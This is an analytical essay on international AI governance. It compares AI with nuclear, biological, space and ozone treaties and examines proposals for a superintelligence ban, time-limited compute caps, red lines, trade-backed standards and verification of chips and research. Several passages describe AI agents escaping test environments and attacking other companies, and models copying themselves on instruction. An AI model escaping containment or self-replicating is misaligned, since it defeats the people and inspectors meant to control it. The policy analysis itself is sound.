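States find it easiest to give up weapons they do not much want. The Outer Space Treaty took only about 16 months from the first drafts to entry into force, partly because a nuclear missile on the ground was cheaper and more accurate than a bomb in orbit. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers doubted their military value and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were too valuable to surrender, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep them and asked the rest not to acquire them. In exchange, the rest got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations, which the five have been slow to honour.

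Advanced AI is valuable to armies and even more valuable to companies, which makes a general ban much less likely. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons have a limit to their usefulness, because a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from having more of them, while no such limit is apparent for AI. But a system that its owner cannot control is a poor weapon, like a germ that might infect the owner's own troops. A red line, a rule that forbids a particular capability or use outright, may therefore be more likely to succeed if it covers only systems that developers cannot reliably control. Governments would still have to agree on which systems those are.

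Having few producers also helps, provided they agree. Two states launched nearly all the rockets in 1967, and a few chemical companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. AI looks favourable in this respect for now. Rafizadeh observes in *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'* that the United States has most of the best computing power and China is a distant second. The vote on autonomous weapons shows the drawback of this concentration, since even 163 votes achieve little when the main producers object.

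The Biological Weapons Convention failed on verification. It has no inspectors, and a fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union began expanding its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Rockets were much easier to monitor because both superpowers could track each other's launches, though they could not always tell what was on board.

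AI combines both situations. Large data centres are easy to spot, but someone outside cannot tell whether the chips are training a dangerous system or predicting the weather. A treaty that relied on signatures alone could fail as the biological one did, and it would probably fail faster if companies could also do the forbidden work on small numbers of ordinary chips.

Good substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible. Companies found other chemicals to replace CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans, and DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, came to support international limits. Chesterman contrasts the ozone layer with climate change and writes that global action is easiest "when the goal is both narrow and shared". There is no substitute for AI in general, but existing systems may be a partial substitute for superintelligence. This favours a narrow ban on superintelligence, if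 negotiators can define what it covers.

### Acting on incomplete evidence about the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol came far too late to stop CFCs from spreading, but governments agreed to its binding rules before the science was settled. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Talks on a general treaty began in 1982, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. When states adopted the protocol in September 1987, researchers were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole. Aircraft measurements released over the following months settled most of the argument.

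The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and it gave poorer countries longer to comply. It also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and it let the parties tighten the cuts on listed chemicals by a large majority vote, without every parliament having to ratify a new text. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely by 2000. A treaty on AI could copy this method, starting with duties that governments already accept and tightening them as evidence of danger accumulates.

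The comparison with the 1987 ozone treaty is only partly encouraging. By then, scientists understood the chemistry well and could measure a hole in the ozone layer. The damage would also build up over decades, so countries had time to strengthen a weak first agreement. They might not have that time with AI if one release could do irreversible harm.

### Is AI like nuclear technology?

Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed an AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. Afina and Lewis (2023) object to this idea in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House. They argue that nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces, whereas AI is mostly software, has countless ordinary uses and is spreading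 to everyone. They add that the dangers of nuclear weapons were plain after Hiroshima, while in 2023 there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk.

The argument that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it does not depend on scarce materials is strong for models that developers have already released, since people can download a model but not plutonium. It is less convincing for training, because a government could control advanced chips somewhat as it controls uranium. Chip controls would be easier to evade, since chips leave no radioactive trace and most buyers have innocent purposes.

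The point about evidence has held up better. The events of 2026 showed that AI agents can escape their test environments and attack other companies, but not that AI could cause extinction. Nuclear controls followed a demonstration that everyone could see, so they are a weak precedent for acting before proof. Afina and Lewis prefer other models, including staged approval like that for new medicines, a scientific panel like the one on climate change, and the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its technical rules. These would suit ordinary AI products well, but none is designed to stop a government determined to build something dangerous.

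A 2023 commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that if the alarmists are right about AI and choose an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". The agency's record partly supports this. Afina and Lewis consider its inspections extraordinarily successful, but acknowledge that it missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the late 1980s and could not stop North Korea's. The agency can report a violation but cannot force a country to disarm. The world has survived these failures because one more nuclear-armed state does not end civilisation. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could, inspections that caught nine out of ten violators would not be enough.

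This supports either stronger controls or lower expectations of treaties. It also suggests that a treaty on AI might not work as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, even if the two looked alike on paper. Inspection can still be useful, because catching most violators lowers the risk, especially if the chance of exposure deters some governments from trying.

### Can people uninvent a technology?

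Contrary to the proverb, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of the knowledge needed to make nuclear weapons could be lost. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and pass on in person. If weapons designers retired without training successors, they argued, their tacit knowledge would disappear, and anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would be engaged in "reinvention rather than simply copying".

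The history of the first bomb supports the two sociologists. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. A later example is Fogbank, a secret material used in some American warheads. When the United States wanted to make it again in the 2000s, it had lost the factory and much of the expertise, and engineers spent years learning to reproduce the material.

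In the 1960s, the US government asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from public sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. In under three years they produced a design that experts judged credible, but they never had to build it. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what else a country would need to build a bomb, including uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in several fields and somewhere to test the device. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes disarmament as the "unmaking" of a system of materials, skills and institutions. A country can dismantle that system even though the physics remains in textbooks.

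How far this applies to AI depends on what has spread. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and copy in forms such as "written documents or computer files". A model's weights fit that definition. Whoever downloads them gets the result of years of engineering without having to understand any of it, so an open-weight model can't be recalled through uninvention.

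Training a new leading model, by contrast, requires engineers to keep thousands of chips working together for months, choose the data and notice when something is going wrong, and they learn much of this on the job. If every country stopped training large models for 20 years, some of the skill would probably fade and the specialised factories would close or make something else. A long ban would therefore be somewhat more durable than the proverb suggests, though a ban of two or three years would hardly affect what people remember.

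AI itself may weaken the argument. As AI systems do more research, more of the skill is contained in files that a laboratory can keep after its engineers retire. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work, which suggests that a model cannot yet supply every kind of practical skill. But that work was manual, whereas training a model takes place almost entirely on computers.

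### When would talks have to start?

If a treaty takes L years, as before, and deployment becomes irreversible in year T, talks must start by year T − L. The table shows this deadline for three combinations of L and T.

| Irreversible in (T) | Years needed (L) | Talks must start by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3 | 2025 | Already too late |
| 2035 | 8 | 2027 | Next year |
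| 2050 | 12 | 2038 | More than a decade left |

These values of L are realistic. The five successful treaties took between about one and seven years from the start of formal talks to entry into force. Some took much longer if we count from the first proposal. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and it came into force 12 years later, in 1970. The laser ban also took 12 years. The true average is longer still, because these figures leave out attempts that failed and never came into force.

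Someone who expects the point of no return in 2028 should therefore not rely much on a new treaty. Even at the exceptional pace of the Outer Space Treaty, talks that began this month would not produce binding rules until April 2028. Governments would do better to use tools that work within months, such as national licences, controls on chips, matching laws in the United States and China, or a pause agreed by the few leading developers.

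Scientists have managed such a pause before. In the mid-1970s biologists halted some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree safety guidelines, which many governments soon turned into laws or conditions for funding. Chesterman warns against nostalgia for Asilomar. Almost all of those biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the leading ones could meet at one conference. AI companies are competing for enormous sums, so a voluntary pause would be harder to arrange and much harder to trust.

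If irreversibility does not come until 2050, which is also the median forecast for AGI among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, governments have time to learn more before choosing their rules. They have slightly less time than the table suggests, because T − L assumes that the talks succeed the first time. If a first attempt takes eight years and fails, and a second takes 12, the first has to begin by 2030.

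Nobody knows T, so a government has to prepare for several dates at once. Suppose it gives a 20% chance to 2028, 40% to 2035 and 40% to 2050, and expects a treaty to take eight years. If talks start in 2027 and succeed, there is an 80% chance that the rules will be ready in time. If talks start in 2030, that chance falls to 40%. The percentages are invented, but they show that the case for starting soon rests mainly on the 2035 date, because with either start a treaty would be too late for 2028 and ready well before 2050.

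Starting talks also commits a government to much less than signing a ban. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It came into force that October. They could move so fast because their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and already knew where they disagreed.

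## What global rules are proposed, and what have governments agreed?

Diplomats who want to prepare for an AI treaty, as negotiators did for the test ban, already have several proposals to discuss. These differ mainly in how much AI development they would stop, and therefore in which irreversible step they would prevent.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Irreversible step it targets |
|---|---|---|
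| Ban on superintelligence | Large training runs, and research that leads to more capable AI | Building a system that nobody can control |
| Temporary limit | Training above a cap, for about five years | The same step, until the limit ends |
| Red lines | Particular abilities or uses, such as self-replication | Release or escape of a system with a forbidden ability |
| International standards | Trade in AI with countries whose rules are too weak | Release or internal use of a dangerous model that nobody has tested |
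| International agency | Dangerous uses, in exchange for access to safe ones | The spread of dangerous AI to more countries |

### A ban on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft's central rule would ban states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or allowing anyone in their territory to do so. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to create superintelligence, states would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer.

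The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can hardly test for that ability, so the draft's working rules limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use in training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in writing, on site |
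| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Companies could keep running existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars. But training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the cap allows, so nobody could train another model on that scale without an exception. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the cap. The draft accepts that nobody can stop people using the open-weight ones, and forbids only large-scale retraining.

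A fixed cap on training computation would also allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap in December 2026 would match one that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations a year earlier. Some advances are more sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as training itself. Its drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here.

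States would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and place it under inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but could still rent monitored chips over a network. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the work. That wording is vague enough to include sabotage or a military attack, which would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power.

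The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, each with a veto, because they have the leading developers. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up. But other governments would be accepting rules they could not change.

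The drafters concede that their treaty would end America's lead, give up some useful AI and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is likely within a decade or two, but if it is a century away, people would live under the treaty's monitoring for generations before the danger was close. They also admit that governments are not yet willing to sign, and suggest starting with milder steps such as transparency.

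### A limit with an end date

The AI Futures Project has a less drastic plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until 2040. Any delay needs a rule for ending it, and most proposals give little detail on this. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) graded several possible rules for a cap on training as follows.

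| When the limit would end | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| When a state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| When countries create a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| When safety research and other preparations are good enough | High | Medium | Medium |

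Finke gives the most weight to tracking the danger, which favours the last rule, but nobody yet knows how to define "good enough". In one trial he describes, attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty relying on the first result would have lifted its limit too soon. Counting incidents is simpler, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage one, and a period without incidents while the limit is in force is poor evidence that lifting it would be safe.

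Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it expire.

Deadlock would end the limit under Finke's plan but preserve it under Scher and colleagues' draft. Finke's limit lapses unless the parties agree to keep it, so a government that wants to resume only has to refuse. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the restrictions last until the danger has passed, and either Washington or Beijing could veto lifting the cap. People who fear an irreversible disaster more than an irreversible treaty will prefer that draft. An intermediate version would let the limit lapse unless, say, two thirds of the parties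 voted to renew it, though a great power that lost the vote might leave.

Finke would let a state leave the treaty on four months' notice if extraordinary events made it necessary, such as a country outside the treaty suddenly acquiring enough chips to compete. The fastest-built leading data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer was ready. If no outside country could catch up, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

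Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still do not accept that it was valid. A state leaving an AI treaty might already have the data centres it needed, and could start a forbidden training run the day its notice expired. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any treaty that leaves the chips in existence has this weakness. Destroying the chips might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but it would also end most current uses of AI.

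### Red lines

Red lines are prohibitions that would leave most AI development alone. Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Their examples of what to prohibit included AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons.

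Governments have not agreed on such a list and, with less than a month left, will almost certainly miss the target. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to bring a set of red lines to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

One of the suggested lines has some official support. In November 2024 Washington and Beijing agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). The agreement was a political statement without inspections, and neither military gave up anything it was known to want. Still, it covers a step that plainly can't be reversed, and the two governments reached it without settling any of their larger disputes.

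Officials can follow a red line on a use of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, by not using it that way. A red line on a capability is harder to apply because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The developer may learn that a model has crossed the line only after training it. The rule can still prevent the model's release, but the developer has to keep the weights from leaking and the model from escaping. If the forbidden capability is escaping, the model may escape before the developer detects it.

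Some lines would also come too late for existing models, since Air and colleagues showed that an open-weight model can already copy itself when told to. A rule against self-replication could still forbid people to tell a model to copy itself, and stop developers from releasing more capable models that did it well. The rule would have to specify a test, since a model that succeeds against undefended targets may fail against ordinary ones. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but that they share no common benchmark. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions.

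### Standards backed by trade

Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in December that he sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI. He proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. In 2023, he and several co-authors made a similar proposal, under which an international organisation would certify countries and leave them to license and supervise companies.

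His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a statement by the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because mistakes there can cost them billions in fines. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

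An AI body could require governments to forbid models that pose serious biological risks and to make developers accept outside monitoring and safety tests. It could also require that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision, and only if people can halt the process. Members would refuse to trade in AI with countries that did not meet these requirements. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials.

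Trager's proposal would greatly shorten *L*, the time it takes to make rules, because it needs no new treaty. The FATF, for example, adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The proposed rules would also cover work inside companies, which matters because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

The comparison with money laundering is weakest for the United States, one of the two countries that most need to accept restraint on AI. Banks fear the FATF's lists largely because they need access to dollars, which gives the United States great influence over other countries. The Netherlands and Taiwan have the means to put pressure on Washington, but they also depend on it for their defence. The body would probably be better at keeping dangerous development out of smaller countries than at restraining the United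 States. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join if enough of their trading partners do, which is possible but untested.

A government can also pass a good law and fail to enforce it. Anyone can check whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents, but not whether companies report them all. Trager proposes filling some of this gap with data from the companies that supply computing power and information that developers agree to share. This could reveal a large training run, but a government could hide a military project by exempting it from reporting.

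Others have also looked to finance for a model. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model because states developed nuclear weapons at identifiable sites, with tests that others could verify, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. A national body could start sooner than an international one, but other countries might hesitate to accept standards written by the leading competitor.

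### An agency that shares the benefits

Simon Chesterman's proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency would copy the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries would get help using AI peacefully and in return renounce its most dangerous forms, including systems that people could not control or contain. More than 30 political leaders have backed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS, though they may not all have the same agency in mind.

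The bargain gives countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. It offers much less to the United States and China, which According to The Korea Times have roughly 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. The nuclear version had the same weakness, since it restrained countries without the bomb more than those with it. Such an agency might keep dangerous AI from spreading to a third or fourth country, but it would not by itself slow the United States or China.

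If the agency handed out a model's weights, every recipient could copy them, and the agency would cause the irreversible spread it was supposed to prevent. Offering the model as a hosted service would let the agency withdraw access from a country that broke the rules. Poorer countries might reasonably object that this left them dependent on whoever ran the computers, as Anthropic's foreign customers were in June.

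### What can inspectors check?

A treaty can deter cheating only if its parties can verify that the others comply. Chips are the easiest thing to check. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China is building its own supply chain, but for now inspectors could watch most new AI chips leave a few factories.

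Chips already in use are harder to find. The first four judgements in this table come from Scher and colleagues, and the last from later work by Aaron Scher alone. All of these judgements are informed guesses, since nobody has tried a worldwide search.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | How hard to find |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, because of its size and power use |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies could probably find it |
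| 1,000 | Unclear |
| Below 100 | May be quite difficult |
| Fewer than 8 | Effectively undetectable |

If inspectors missed a small cluster, it would not matter much at first. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations. But if methods kept improving threefold each year, the computing needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. The same 16 chips could then train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about nine days. Chip inspections alone would therefore only delay such training, and the delay would shrink each year unless research slowed as well.

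Inspectors who have found a data centre must also work out what its chips are doing. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure the power supply or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Devices built into the chips might eventually replace some of these inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand a competent government's attempts to defeat them.

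It is harder to tell whether a finished model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 the drafters thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement now looks outdated, given Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does under light supervision. If AI systems can do the research, a rule that checks only training would miss the research done by finished models, and inspectors would have to examine what people ask models to do. The companies' customers would have good reason to object, because these checks could expose private conversations and trade secrets.

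### Checking research

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) returned to the hardest part of his draft treaty and listed 28 ways to detect forbidden research or make it less likely. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, so a determined group could do such work in secret. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

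This gives inspectors one of their best opportunities to find undeclared methods. They could require developers to submit the code for any training run on a monitored cluster, and then check it. A secret team could still invent a new method, but could not use it in a large monitored data centre without showing it to the inspectors. The check would fail if the team had its own large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

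The small number of experts also makes secret AI projects easier to detect. Perhaps tens of thousands of people could contribute to leading AI research, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants on a secret AI project might value asylum for their families more than money.

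If each person in a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, regardless of what the others did, a project with 100 people would have a 95% chance of exposure within three years, but one with five people would have only a 14% chance. The 1% rate is invented, and a police state could make reporting much rarer. Still, automation would make secret projects harder for inspectors to detect, because a project that replaces most of its researchers with AI has fewer people who might report it.

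Outlawing the research would deter most people even without inspections. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but warns that this figure is speculative. Law-abiding companies would stop, investors would withdraw, and few academics would risk prison. But the remaining research would include secret government programmes, which have the most money and the best security. A 90% fall in effort would also matter less if AI systems had made each remaining researcher ten times as productive.

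Several of the proposed checks are intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, review of their papers before publication, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is unsure how easy a research ban would be to verify, and his uncertainty seems justified. There is much better evidence that chips and large training runs can be checked, so a treaty that began with those could be verified with more confidence, though it would need a way to lower its thresholds as methods improved.

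### Could America and China check each other?

Critics of a slowdown say it would bind only one side. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that satellites could not detect AI progress, that inspectors could not check companies across a country as large and closed as China, and that America alone would restrain itself. The newsletter compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, in which it says the United States promised to cut emissions immediately while China promised only that its emissions would peak by about 2030.

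The claim about satellites is wrong for the largest data centres but largely right for research. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1991 that allowed on-site inspections of their nuclear forces. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty came into force in 1994, but the United States and the Soviet successor states carried out hundreds of inspections over the next few years. Heavily armed rivals do sometimes accept inspectors, then, though this does not show that China would accept them for AI. The complaint about unequal promises is a reason to give both countries the same cap. The leading country would still give up more under an equal cap, because its lead would stop growing.

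In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, reject the argument that America must race because it could not check on China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs in advance and had enforceable brakes. For example, the two governments might agree that if a model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, every developer would suspend similar tests until it had fixed the flaw. Such a rule would be less demanding than a permanent cap, and easier to justify to voters because it would apply only after something had gone wrong. But it would be useless if the first warning were an event that could not be reversed.

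Imperfect verification can still make restraint worthwhile. In the earlier example of two states that both feared losing control, each should hold back if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. Inspections that caught most large violations might give each state that confidence. They would not be enough for a government that thought one secret success would give its rival permanent supremacy, and some officials in both Washington and Beijing may think so.

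### Which rules are binding now?

None of the proposals above is in force. Existing rules and institutions deal mostly with ordinary harms, exchange information or rely on voluntary cooperation.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it does about advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify it, once it is in force | Protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on capability |
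| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies that offer models in the EU | Makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
| American executive order of June 2026 | Not for developers, since it relies on voluntary steps | Aims to improve the security of leading models |
| American-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | No | Keeps decisions about nuclear weapons with people |
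| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Assesses evidence for governments |
| American-Chinese channel for AI incidents | No | Would let each government warn the other, but was not yet operating in mid-November |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention to countries outside Europe. The convention is the first treaty devoted to AI, and it shows that governments can agree on one. But it does not cover national defence, and states may exempt work that protects national security. It also does not cover most research until someone uses or tests the system in a way that could affect people's rights. A secret military project to build superintelligence would therefore fall outside the convention, and so might a company's early experiments.

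The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on the most capable models. It reaches American and Chinese companies that want European customers, but not a company that keeps its model out of Europe. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, because the standards and tools for checking compliance were not ready. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney, 2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models did not change. Parts of the Act still needed 16 more months of technical preparation after governments had passed it, so *L* can keep growing after rules are in force.

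The General Assembly created the 40-member UN scientific panel in August 2025. The panel can tell governments what the evidence shows but cannot oblige them to act. The Security Council could in principle impose binding duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 gave company leaders and scientists a prominent hearing but produced no rules.

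### Where governments stand

The American government opposes binding global rules. On 19 November President Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of AI, as he had in September. But after he met President Xi Jinping in September, his administration announced the incident channel with Beijing and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. In an emergency like the Hugging Face attack, the channel could prevent days of confusion about who was responsible, but the two governments would first have to get it working.

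Some legislators want to go much further and ban the development of superintelligence. A British bill and an American proposal would each do this, but neither is law. A British ban would do little to stop American or Chinese developers. An American ban would cover many of the leading companies. It could give China the assurance it would need before accepting limits of its own, or it could give China an opportunity to overtake the United States.

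China is more willing to talk about international cooperation. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and it has since published a third version of its AI safety framework, which stresses risk management and human control. Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, suggests that Beijing has its own reasons for caution, because an AI that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten the Communist Party's hold on the country. That is a plausible motive for domestic controls, but it does not prove that China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, and Lee expects that neither country will want to slow down first.

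Other governments have less computing power but large markets. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to admit AI products only if the developer has allowed independent audits and tested its models before deployment. A company might ignore this condition if South Africa imposed it alone, but it could hardly do so if the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil imposed it together. Those governments would have to accept going without the best models if a company refused, and their own businesses would press them to give in. The condition would have no effect on a model that its developer never tried to sell.
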